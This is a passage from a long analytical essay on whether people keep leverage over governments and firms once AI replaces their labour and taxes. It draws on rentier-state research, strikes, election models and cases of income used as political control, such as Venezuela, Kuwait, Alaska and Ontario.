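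### What a hospital could borrow

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she found that these groups had clear membership, watched how people used the resource, and had cheap ways to settle disputes. Their penalties also started out mild. In some Japanese villages, patrols that caught people gathering from the common woodland out of season took a little cash and saké from them. Only people who kept offending risked being cut off by their neighbours.

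In the example of Denise and Carl, one missed favour ends the arrangement for good, even though Denise might have been ill. A mild first penalty avoids this by letting an honest person put things right. It also reassures everyone else that somebody is watching.

The same methods could help a hospital whose nurses all have an ample income. Suppose a nurse would pay $50 a month to avoid the tedium of logging every dose of morphine, and the hospital has a 10% chance each month of noticing if she doesn't do it. Shapiro and Stiglitz's reasoning about wages implies that she will keep the log if her place on the ward is worth at least $50 ÷ 0.1 = $500 to her. That value doesn't have to come from her salary, since she may like her colleagues or be proud of being good at something difficult. If software compared the log with the drug cabinet and raised the monthly chance of detection to 50%, her place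 would need to be worth only $100 to her.

A hospital could first speak privately to a nurse accused of misconduct, then take away her key to the drug cabinet, then suspend her, and finally ask the licensing body to act. At each stage, someone outside her team should hear her side. These hearings are little burden to the hospital if the accusation is true, and they protect good nurses from a colleague with a grudge. Without them, good nurses may leave, since they don't need the money.

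These methods suit some jobs much better than others. Plenty of people would be sorry to lose a place on a lifeboat crew, but few would miss cleaning hospital wards at night. The hospital would have to pay a great deal for that work or have machines do it. The methods also work better when people are easy to replace. If AI leaves few useful roles and many people want them, losing one could hurt even without a salary. If nobody else wants the job, the manager may put up with a careless nurse, much as the Ju/'hoansi put up with lazy relatives they couldn't do without.

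A close-knit team may also protect its own members at the expense of outsiders. If a popular nurse steals morphine, her colleagues may prefer to keep quiet, and the patient who went without it has no say. Patients would need someone outside the ward who could read the log and act on it. The hospital could pay an inspector to do this, but the inspector might not need the salary either, so it would help to let several people who don't depend on each other's goodwill read the log.

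### The price of informal order

Groups that keep order through approval and exclusion can punish people merely for being different. The Ju/'hoansi drove out a woman for her relationships with men from another ethnic group. For many years kibbutzim barred members from studying certain subjects. Law was one of them, partly because a lawyer could easily find work elsewhere.

Cliques are a risk too, especially where nobody admits to being in charge. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s, the American feminist Jo Freeman described women's groups that had rejected formal leaders. Circles of friends ended up making the decisions, and since these friends held no office, the other members couldn't remove them. Newcomers can struggle to gain acceptance even on Wikipedia, which has many formal rules. Aaron Halfaker and colleagues argue in *The Rise and Decline of an Open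 Collaboration System* (2013) that the site lost active editors after 2007 partly because established editors, helped by automated tools, rejected more work from well-meaning newcomers.

People whom everyone shuts out are the worst off. An employee can sometimes challenge a dismissal in court, but no court can order neighbours to talk to someone. A secure income would let an outcast eat and pay the rent while looking for other company, but it would also weaken the threat of exclusion. This seems a reasonable trade for most misconduct, such as skipping choir practice or editing badly, but not for violence, which calls for police and courts in any case.

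### Calhoun's mice

People who think abundance destroys societies often cite a mouse experiment that the American researcher John Calhoun described in *Death Squared* (1973). In 1968 he put four pairs of mice into a pen about 2.6 metres square, with no predators and as much food, water and nesting material as they could use. The colony grew to 2,200 within about a year and a half. By then, many females were neglecting or attacking their young, and some males had withdrawn from the others and did little but eat, sleep and groom themselves. Eventually the mice stopped breeding, and the colony died out.

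Calhoun's experiment can't show that abundance was to blame, because he didn't vary it. He had no matching colony that was just as crowded but short of food, or one with plenty of food and a way out. The mice were crowded, confined and descended from only eight animals, and any of these could have contributed. Calhoun blamed crowding. He thought too many young mice had grown up with no place in the colony's social life, which is a little like a world without jobs. But people, unlike the mice, can start a new club or move to another town, and in most rich countries they have too few children to cause such crowding.

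## What keeps governments and firms accountable if they no longer need people's work or taxes?

The Wikimedia Foundation gave way over its ban of Fram, a Wikipedia editor, partly because it relied on volunteers. People have similar leverage over governments and firms, which need their labour, taxes, purchases and obedience.

The argument that AI could end people's hold over institutions starts from the claim that institutions serve people partly because they need things people can withhold, such as work and taxes. If AI supplied or replaced those things, institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have fewer ways to make them.

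| What people supply | What happens when they withhold it | What AI could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Ports, hospitals and power stations stop | The work itself |
| Taxes | The government runs short of money | Earn profits that the government can tax |
| Purchases | Firms lose sales | Serve owners, governments and other firms |
| Obedience | Orders go nowhere | Run the weapons, the cameras and the paperwork |

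A mayor who no longer needs residents' taxes may still need their votes. So the loss of people's economic leverage would greatly weaken accountability only if that leverage explains much of today's accountability, or if votes and courts would stop working without it.

### Two versions of the argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, distinguish two ways people keep institutions on their side. One is explicit, such as voting or joining a boycott. The other is implicit and comes from institutions needing people to run them. For example, a government that wants a strong economy has to keep its workers healthy and educated, even if no voter asks for schools. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the implicit kind matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

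Some researchers expect governments and firms to give up human control gradually, through decisions that each make sense at the time. A ministry replaces some of its staff because AI is faster, and a rival country's ministry does the same to keep up. Ministers still win elections, but they rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. Firms that have replaced their workers with AI can spend the savings on lobbying against laws that would slow the process. Nobody has to plan this, and every AI system involved could be doing exactly what its users asked.

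Drago and Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that states and large companies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. AI would remove the first reason. Like some oil states, a state that lived on AI profits would earn nothing by educating its citizens. And a state that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind rivals that didn't.

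The two versions differ most over who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine mainly fear control by a small group of human owners and rulers, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues fear that eventually nobody would be in charge, because even owners and ministers would no longer understand or direct the systems working for them.

Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and spread AI widely, so that ordinary people own and use it and stay economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues instead propose measuring how much influence people are losing and limiting how much passes to AI, but admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They are also wary of relying on the state to share out the wealth, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

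Even without the first of Drago and Laine's two reasons, the second remains, so their argument also depends on votes and the threat of revolt becoming weaker. They argue that mass surveillance and cheap armed drones would weaken the threat of revolt. Their case that votes would weaken rests mostly on history. They argue that farming societies were nearly all strict hierarchies, and that industrial ones became freer largely because industrial states needed educated workers and prosperous customers. If that is right, democracy might not last long once people are no longer needed. But the claim is about change over centuries, so it is little help in predicting how quickly a country with working courts and elections would lose them.

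### Do people demand more from a government that taxes them?

Oil-rich states are the closest thing to a test of this question. A rentier state gets most of its money from a source such as oil instead of taxing its people. According to rentier-state theory, such a government can ignore the public, and people who pay no tax take less interest in what it spends. The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for differences in income and religion. Low taxes seemed to be only part of the reason. Oil also paid for larger security forces, and countries could grow rich from it without the changes in education and work that help people organise.

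Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo thought the link between oil and authoritarian rule might be a coincidence. Many oil countries had weak states and strongmen before anyone found oil. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and asked whether countries became less democratic as their oil income grew. Generally they didn't, and in some tests oil seemed to help democracy.

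Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that these long histories hide a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Then governments took over the industry and the price soared. Using Haber and Menaldo's own data, Andersen and Ross found that from about 1980, oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

If they are right, accountability depends on whether the government itself gets the money. With AI, most of it might go to private companies. The government would still need taxes, but it would collect them from a handful of firms instead of millions of households, and those firms would gain the leverage that ordinary taxpayers had lost. But oil states still need human soldiers and clerks, and they may eventually run out of oil. A state funded by AI might not face either limit, so the danger could be greater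 than the record of oil states suggests.

Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, directly tested how taxes affect the people who pay them, which the evidence so far does not show. The study took place in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where most people had never paid a formal tax. In 2016 the provincial government randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its tax collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered the owners, wrote a tax number on a wall of each house and asked for the property tax on the spot. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. Only 0.1% of them paid, compared with 11.6% of owners in the neighbourhoods that collectors visited.

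Congo had postponed its elections indefinitely, so Weigel worked with the government to create other ways for people to have a say, as he explains on a World Bank blog. Residents could attend public meetings with officials or put an anonymous assessment of the government in a box downtown. The tax campaign raised the share who did either by about 5 percentage points, or 31%, which implies roughly 21% instead of 16%. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

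Residents on the tax register took part more than those who weren't on it. Residents who paid were no more likely to take part than those who didn't, so paying itself didn't seem to increase participation. Many came to bargain. One asked why people should pay when the government was doing nothing about the erosion that threatened their neighbourhoods. This fits the idea that taxpayers have leverage because they can refuse to pay.

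But the visits also convinced people that the government was more capable and had more of a duty to provide services, so some may have come because complaining now seemed worthwhile. If so, visits from officials asking about the drains might have had the same effect as visits asking for money. The experiment can't rule this out, because no neighbourhood got visits that only asked about services.

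Research using other methods also suggests that taxes make people demand more of their governments, according to the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD). But there are exceptions. Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues found in a 2019 paper, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, that people were as ready to take action over oil money as over tax money. Perhaps people guard any money they believe belongs to them. If so, a public share in AI profits could keep citizens interested in how the government spends that money, even if nobody paid income tax.

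The bargain also seems weaker in the other direction, when a government gives people a say in order to raise more tax. IGC's *Can participatory budgeting build government legitimacy and tax revenues in weak states?* describes a scheme in Sierra Leone that let people discuss local budgets by mobile phone. The scheme made the government seem more legitimate, but only people who already supported the government paid more tax.

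People in Kananga were meeting the tax collector for the first time, whereas AI might end taxes that people have paid all their lives. Nobody has tested what happens when such taxes end. People who have complained about public services for decades may well keep doing so after they stop paying.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

According to Drago and Laine, Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Norway is among the world's most democratic countries, while hereditary rulers still govern Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf monarchies. The obvious explanation is that Norway had democratic institutions before it had oil. When drillers found a large oilfield off its coast in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with competent officials and little corruption. In the Gulf, ruling families already held power when the oil money arrived, and the money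 helped them keep it.

Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. They also quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries without a similar history could easily copy Norway. This suggests that today's established democracies are in a better position to face AI than most oil states were when they discovered oil.

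Norway is less reassuring than it looks, however, because its government still needs nurses, teachers and taxpayers. Most of its revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs. Norway shows that a democracy can handle an enormous windfall while it depends on its people, but the worry about AI is about governments that no longer need them.

Some rentier states also look after people who can't hold them to account. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to rulers' fear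 of revolt. The sultan of Oman faced an armed rebellion when he came to power, and spent heavily to win people over.

Omanis are much better off because of the sultan's spending, but they couldn't vote him out, and a ruler who stopped fearing them could stop spending. Drago and Laine think advanced AI would give rulers less and less reason to fear their people.

Norway also made its oil windfall hard to waste by putting it in a public fund, which is now worth more than $300,000 per person. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that a capable state could turn AI profits into public assets in the same way. But AI profits, unlike an oilfield, can move abroad, and a country that only imports AI services might have very little to tax.

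### Strikers

In March 1920 right-wing troops seized Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Trade unions called a general strike that cut off the city's water, gas and trams, many civil servants ignored the new government's orders, and the central bank refused to hand over money. Kapp gave up after four days. If machines had run the waterworks and the ministries, his opponents would have had to find another way to stop him.

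In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig used data on who took part in mass opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class did better than others at bringing about democracy, and the evidence was more consistent for the workers. This fits the idea that rulers give way to people who can stop production.

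But industrial workers also tend to have unions, with leaders, membership lists and experience of acting together. If organisation is what mattered, people without jobs could organise too, though it would be harder without meeting at a factory every morning.

People whom nobody needs as workers have sometimes won concessions. In January 2005, Russian pensioners protested, and in places blocked main roads, after the government replaced free travel and other benefits with small cash payments. The government raised pensions, and many regions brought back free or cheap travel. The pensioners had power because they could cause disruption and embarrass the government, and perhaps because police officers were reluctant to drag elderly people off the roads. If robots replaced those officers, protesters might lose that protection.

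Historians and economists disagree about why rulers shared power, and *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews the main explanations. Rulers who needed mass armies often had to offer soldiers something in return, and most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. Industrialists also came to depend on educated workers. AI would weaken both reasons for sharing power.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens aren't noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence, since the strikers in Berlin won without much shooting. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) takes the opposite view and cites research by Aidt and Jensen, who found that between 1820 and 1938, European countries extended the vote when the threat of revolution was greater. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay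 on the forum LessWrong, argues that industrial workers and taxpayers had unusual leverage by historical standards, but concedes that no theory of what caused democracy is generally accepted. Democracy could also survive the loss of whatever created it, since many countries kept universal suffrage after they stopped conscripting soldiers.

### Customers

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, but firms' dependence on it may not give them enough reason to keep people well off. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) explain that a firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings, while the harm from the lost spending is spread across all firms.

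For example, suppose there are 100 equal firms, and one of them saves $10,000 a year by replacing a worker with AI. The worker then spends $30,000 less, spread evenly among the firms, and half of each lost sale would have been profit. The firms together lose $15,000 in profit, more than the $10,000 saved. But the firm that replaced the worker bears only $150 of this, so it comes out $9,850 ahead. Every firm faces the same choice, and they can all end up poorer. (This assumes that whoever receives the money instead doesn't spend it at the same firms.)

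In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, only a tax on automation removes the problem, because it charges each firm for the harm it does to other firms. A basic income does not remove it, and neither does giving workers shares in the firms. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) also considers how owners, as well as workers, could lose from automation. So owners might have good reason to protect the public's purchasing power and still fail to do it.

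Even if they succeeded, the public might gain little leverage, because the owners would be supplying the customers' money and could spend it themselves, as Leicht notes in *AI & Jobs*. A government could also make customers more important, for example by letting patients choose which hospital receives the public money for their treatment. But the government would have to want to do this, and the patients' leverage would ultimately come from their votes.

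### People who can refuse orders

Governments need people to carry out repression, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, when hardline Soviet officials tried to seize power, the officers of an elite unit declined to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out. The coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove this safeguard by running surveillance and weapons without soldiers or police who might hesitate.

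The number of people needed to carry out an illegal order could greatly affect whether anyone exposes it. Suppose an order needs 300 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of refusing and telling a journalist. The chance that none of them does is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. If AI reduces the number needed to 10, the chance rises to $0.99^{10}$, or about 90%. In practice, people copy one another, so refusals cluster, and one officer's refusal may matter more or less than these figures suggest. But a ruler who needs fewer people can also choose them more carefully.

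Employees can restrain firms in the same way. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. But leverage over an institution serves the public only if the people who hold it want it to, and OpenAI's employees used theirs to defeat a formal check on their chief executive, Sam Altman. The board, whose job was to hold him to account, dismissed him in November 2023. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within five days.

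Individual resignations have had less immediate effect. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Public attention to the dangers of AI rose sharply. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

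A resignation like this can hurt a company because it loses someone useful and the public hears a warning from someone who knows what goes on inside. If AI did the research, losing a researcher would no longer slow the company down. The warning could still influence the public, but only while companies employed people who knew enough to give one.

An AI system might also refuse an illegal order if its makers had trained it to. That could restrain a general who misused a system that somebody else controlled, but it would do less to restrain the people who controlled the training.

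### Would elections survive on their own?

The simplest reply is that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues. Politicians want to win elections, and a displaced worker's vote counts as much as a billionaire's. Recent economic models reach opposite conclusions about whether that would be enough to keep governments and firms accountable.

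*Democratic regulation of AI in the workplace* (Roy and Saha, 2025) models two parties that compete for votes by promising to limit automation or share its proceeds. When AI is only moderately productive, the parties may slow automation because voters fear for their jobs. When AI is highly productive, they allow as much automation as possible and distribute the whole surplus among the working population. Most workers end up better off, even though any of them could lose their job.

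Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, are much gloomier. They begin with a government that serves the owners of capital and faces workers who might revolt. If it neither shares the wealth nor represses anyone, the chance that it survives is:

$\frac{1}{\beta} \times \frac{s_L}{s_K}$

Here $s_L$ is labour's share of national income, $s_K$ is capital's share, and $\beta$ measures how strong the threat of revolt is. If $\beta$ is 2 and labour gets 60% of income, the government has a 75% chance of surviving. That chance falls to 50% if automation cuts labour's share to 50%, and to about 21% if it cuts labour's share to 30%.

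The government can reduce the danger of revolt by sharing wealth or by repressing people. Sharing costs more as automation advances because the gap it has to make up keeps growing, while repression takes a fixed share of output however much work machines do. So the government eventually switches to repression, unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive.

Acemoglu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a democracy in which workers vote for the highest tax rate they can collect, $\tau$. Owners can try to install a repressive government, which costs a share $R$ of output and leaves a chance $\chi$ that a revolt succeeds anyway. Once there is a great deal of capital and machines do nearly everything, democracy leaves the owners with $1 - \tau$ of output, and repression leaves them with $(1 - \chi)(1 - R)$ on average. They prefer a coup when:

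$\tau > 1 - (1 - \chi)(1 - R)$

In one of the paper's illustrations, $R$ is 65% and $\chi$ is 5%, so owners would tolerate any tax rate below about 67%. But if AI surveillance made repression cheaper and $R$ fell to 20%, they would prefer a coup at any rate above 24%, which is less than most rich democracies now collect in taxes as a share of national income. Acemoglu and colleagues also mention that AI could make repression cheaper, though their main result doesn't depend on it.

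The two models disagree because Roy and Saha assume that elections continue, while Acemoglu and colleagues let the owners end them. Neither model shows how easy that would be. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that owners act together and care only about their income, and that a democracy has no loyal officers or independent judges to defend it. Real owners compete with each other, and many would want courts to protect their property from whoever ran the new regime. Some would also object to a coup on principle.

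The model also leaves out most of what this section has discussed. In it, workers influence the government only because they might revolt, since there are too few potential rebels for their absence from work to matter. So we can learn nothing about strikes from it, and it implies that even people whose labour is worthless would keep some influence as long as they posed a threat of revolt.

*Crisis without Collapse* suggests why democratic rights might outlast the threat of unrest that produced them. A frightened ruler can promise to share wealth and then break the promise once the crowd goes home, so crowds demand the vote and constitutional rights, which are harder to take back. On this account, people designed these institutions to work even when nobody was in the streets. However, the people who won them could usually go back to the streets if somebody tried to take them away.

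### How thick is the veneer?

In the pessimists' view, which Leicht calls the "thin veneer", democracy, welfare and charity depend on hard leverage and would soon erode without it. The opposite view, which he calls "deep utopia", is that people share because they want to, and will share more as they get richer. The AI company Mechanize defends a version of this. Steven Pinker made the related point in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that countries spend more on education, health care and social insurance as they grow richer. Sterri uses this as an example of the optimistic view in *AI and the Transition Paradox*.

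This trend is hard to explain by leverage alone. Leicht notes that it continued even as military technology reduced the number of soldiers governments needed, which should have made ordinary people less threatening. Sterri replies that welfare states resulted from long struggles, often led by organised workers. Both could be true, since a union might win a pension scheme that voters then keep expanding because they like it.

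Pensioners are probably the best evidence that people can do well without being useful to an employer. Governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, and young people mostly don't object. But pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them worked for decades, and nearly everyone has parents and expects to grow old. People who had never worked and never would might get less sympathy.

Leicht takes a middle position, the "thick veneer", in which habit and shared values would keep institutions running for some time after AI took over all the work. But people support welfare partly because they can imagine needing it. The few who still mattered economically would slowly stop identifying with everyone else and start to wonder why they were paying for welfare. By the time the public noticed this change, people would have no leverage to reverse it.

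As evidence, Leicht cites the American government's recent cuts to foreign aid, which was cheap, did a lot of good and went to people who had no hold over the United States. The example is worrying, but it also partly supports the other side. The United States ran a large aid programme for more than sixty years, for strategic as well as generous reasons, even though most of the people it helped could not vote in American elections or go on strike there. Citizens who can vote are in a stronger position than those recipients were.

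Leicht's view seems the most plausible of the three, but it is also the hardest to disprove, because good results for a decade or two would fit both it and the optimists' view. One way to test it is to study groups that have already lost their economic importance, such as former mining towns. If votes are not enough without economic leverage, these towns' schools and hospitals should fall further and further behind those of other towns with the same number of voters and the same needs.

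Another test would be to follow democracies as they come to rely less on taxing people. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Drago and Laine suggest watching for governments' mix of revenue sources to become more like an oil state's. Researchers could then check whether governments still lose elections and leave office, obey judges who rule against them, and tolerate hostile newspapers. Welfare spending would be a poor substitute for these measures, because Oman scores well on child health even though its government isn't accountable to its people.

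Sterri argues that people need leverage to win new protections, such as a public stake in AI companies, and that they lose some of it with every job AI takes over. If they wait to see how things turn out, they could have too little leverage left to win those protections. Even an optimist might therefore want to secure them while strikes still work, since little is lost by acting early if the optimists are right.

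## Does the leverage disappear, or pass to whoever pays the income?

If people win a guaranteed income while they still have the leverage to demand one, they will then depend on whoever pays it. A single payer may have more power over them than any employer does, because they can't switch to another payer the way workers can switch employers.

Suppose Denise earns $3,000 a month driving her school bus. If her manager fires her, she receives $1,000 a month in benefit and finds a similar job after about five months, so she loses $10,000. Now suppose the buses drive themselves and she lives on a state income of $3,000 a month, with no job or other benefit available if it stops. If an official stops the payment for good, she loses $3,000 a month for the rest of her life. Over 30 years, that is equivalent to losing about $500,000 today, if she values money half a percent less for each month she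 has to wait for it.

A threat that large can work even if the payer rarely finds out what she does. With a 1% chance of discovery, the manager's threat deters her only from things worth less than $100 to her, while the official's deters her from anything worth less than $5,000, which might include going to a demonstration. So a single payer could influence people's private lives far more than most employers can.

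The threat is also cheaper for a government to carry out than for an employer. A government saves money when it stops someone's income, whereas a bus company that fires a good driver for her politics has to train a replacement and may see her go to a competitor.

Leon Trotsky, a leader of the Russian Revolution, wrote from exile in *The Revolution Betrayed* (1937) that where the state is the only employer, people who oppose it slowly starve. He said the old rule that people who didn't work wouldn't eat had been replaced by a new one, "who does not obey shall not eat". In the 1970s Soviet Jews who applied to emigrate often lost their jobs, and the police could then prosecute them for not working.

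The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose politics were nearly the opposite of Trotsky's, put the remark at the head of a chapter in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) to warn against central planning. He thought a worker without property is still fairly free if many employers compete, because none of them controls all the jobs. He also thought a rich country could guarantee everyone enough food, shelter and clothing without endangering freedom. But he could assume that most people would also have wages, and a state income gives the state much more power over people who have no other income.

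### Payers that have used this power

In late 2003 several million Venezuelans signed petitions for a vote on removing President Hugo Chávez, and in 2004 the government circulated a list of the signers among public offices. In *The Price of Political Opposition* (2011), Chang-Tai Hsieh and colleagues matched the list to household surveys to compare how signers and other voters fared before and after its release. The signers' earnings fell by about 5%, and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points.

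Those losses are modest, probably because most Venezuelans still worked for private employers, who had less reason to care about the list. People who depend on the state for everything would have more to lose. After the economy collapsed, many Venezuelans relied on subsidised food that the government distributed using a state identity card. In the 2018 presidential election, government supporters set up stalls near polling stations where people could have the card scanned after voting. The scan didn't reveal how anyone had voted, but voters who needed the food might not have wanted to rely on that.

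Kuwait is closer to having a single payer. Oil money lets the state employ most working citizens and provide free health care and help with housing. A person's claim to all this depends on citizenship, which the government has been revoking since 2024. By May 2025 the news agency AFP had counted more than 37,000 people who had lost it, at least 26,000 of them women. Kuwait has about 1.5 million citizens, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026), so this is roughly one in 40.

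Kuwait has continued to revoke citizenship. A round in June 2026 named 2,193 people and also took citizenship from dependants who had acquired it through them (Basir, 2026, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 2,193 in new decrees*). In October another 415 people lost theirs, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar (The National, 2026, *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown*). The latest decision, in early December, covered 33 people (Arab Times, 2026, *Kuwait Revokes Citizenship of 33 Individuals*).

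The government says many of these people got their citizenship with forged papers or have a second nationality, which Kuwait forbids. It also took citizenship from thousands of women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis, though nobody accused most of them of wrongdoing. It said these women could keep their benefits, but they now depend on ministers to keep that promise.

Most of the recent revocations don't seem to be punishments for dissent. But Kuwait's nationality law also lets the government revoke citizenship in the higher interest of the state, and in 2014 it took citizenship from several critics, including a media owner and a former opposition member of parliament. Anyone who has doubtful paperwork, or whose relatives got their citizenship through them, therefore has a reason to keep quiet. It is hard to measure how many people have kept quiet for this reason, since deciding not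 to criticise a government leaves little evidence.

Democracies have also taken away people's income for political reasons. Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant to the United States, qualified for a state pension in 1955 after contributing for 19 years. The government deported him the following year because he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, when membership was legal, and stopped his pension. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension by five votes to four, ruling that he had no property right to the money.

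### When a democracy attaches conditions

Most conditions on benefits have nothing to do with politics. In Britain, about a million people aged 16 to 24 are neither working nor studying. In November, the Department for Work and Pensions' *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026), an independent review led by the former minister Alan Milburn, proposed rebuilding the benefits system for them. Young people would receive a Youth Allowance at the standard rate for under-25s, without the extra money that some now get for poor health. They would normally have to take part in a support programme, and could lose the allowance if they didn't.

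In return, the state would guarantee every young person a route into education, training, work experience or a job. In his *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review* (2026), Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, told parliament that "opportunity must be matched by responsibility". The government accepted the guarantee but hasn't committed to the allowance. Existing benefits continue for now, and a detailed plan is due next year, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *The independent Young People and Work Review* (2026).

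Supporters of conditions have a reasonable case. Hill (2026), in *Re:Act Milburn Review*, welcomes the possibility of withdrawing the allowance, citing evidence that conditions help people into work. Many taxpayers will also pay more willingly if they think recipients are doing their part. But when Britain tightened its rules in 1996, crime rose more in the places most affected.

Before the Milburn review was published, the New Economics Foundation warned in *Five tests for the Milburn review* (2026) that young people can't plan for the long term if they can't afford the basics now. Lee (2026), in *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, objects that "government-defined participation" leaves out unpaid work such as raising children, and doubts that young people's survival should depend on participation if AI is closing off entry-level jobs.

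That last objection becomes stronger as AI advances. Requiring people to look for work makes some sense while employers are hiring. If hardly anyone is hiring, the same rule mainly tests whether people obey officials. A government could require volunteering or study instead, but officials would then have to decide which activities deserved an income.

It also matters how much discretion those officials have. Freedman (2026) explains in *Is this the future of the welfare state?* that the Milburn plan would move Britain from rigid national rules towards local discretion. An adviser could then excuse a young woman who missed an appointment because her mother was ill, where a rigid rule might cut her payment. But he could also punish her for being rude, and she would find it harder to prove that he had broken a rule.

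Some conditions still seem legitimate. Since 2016, Australia has withheld some family payments from parents who don't vaccinate their children, unless there is a medical reason not to. Parents know the rule in advance and can easily comply, and an unvaccinated child can infect others. A condition is much harder to defend if it concerns someone's opinions, or if people can't appeal to someone independent.

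The opposite objection is that unconditional money makes people dependent. *UBI Breeds Dependence and Restricts Opportunity* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, makes this argument. The American trial of $1,000 a month offers some support if dependence means giving up work, since recipients worked slightly less. Working less would matter less if machines did the work, although people might lose skills they would need if the payments stopped.

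Dependence can also mean relying on someone who can take the money away, and this is the more serious risk in a world without jobs. A person with no other income depends on the payer just as much when the payment has conditions, and the conditions give the payer more reasons to stop it.

### How secure is an unearned income?

Even an income that officials can't withhold from an individual may disappear for everyone. Prochazka (2026) notes in *How basic income became impossible to ignore* that people can plan around some public payments but not others.

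Alaska had paid its dividend for 34 years when Governor Bill Walker cut it in 2016 from about $2,050 per resident to $1,022. Oil prices had crashed, leaving the state with a large deficit, so he vetoed part of the money the legislature had approved. A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that state law fixed the amount and that the governor couldn't veto it.

In 2017 the state supreme court ruled against them, holding that Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the oil fund but not the dividend. The legislature has to approve the money each year, as it does for schools or roads, and the governor can veto it. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to restore the full dividend. But the legislature repeatedly approved less than the old formula would have paid.

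The cut gave the governor little leverage over any particular Alaskan, because it reduced everyone's payment equally. A payment that goes to everyone by the same rule is hard to use against critics. But Alaska does make some exceptions, such as denying the dividend to people who spent part of the previous year in prison for a serious crime.

Ontario's pilot shows how little protection people have when their income comes from a government trial. In 2017 the Canadian province began a three-year pilot with about 4,000 people on low incomes. A single person could receive up to C$16,989 a year, minus half of anything they earned. During the 2018 election campaign, Doug Ford's Progressive Conservatives indicated that they would keep the pilot. They won, announced in July that they were cancelling it, and made the last payments in March 2019. Some participants had already enrolled in college or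 signed leases they could no longer afford. Participants asked a court to overturn the decision, but it refused to interfere with how the government spent public money.

A government can also take away an established benefit quickly. The Otago Daily Times reported a case in New Zealand under the headline *Thousands of young people to lose unemployment benefit after law changed under urgency*. "Urgency" lets parliament pass a law faster than usual. In Taiwan, by contrast, people can't be sure when the next payment will come, because each round has needed its own decision. Taiwan gave everyone cash in 2023 and again in 2025. A third round was before the legislature in mid-2026, along with a bill to make such payments automatic, according to Prochazka's *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent* (2026).

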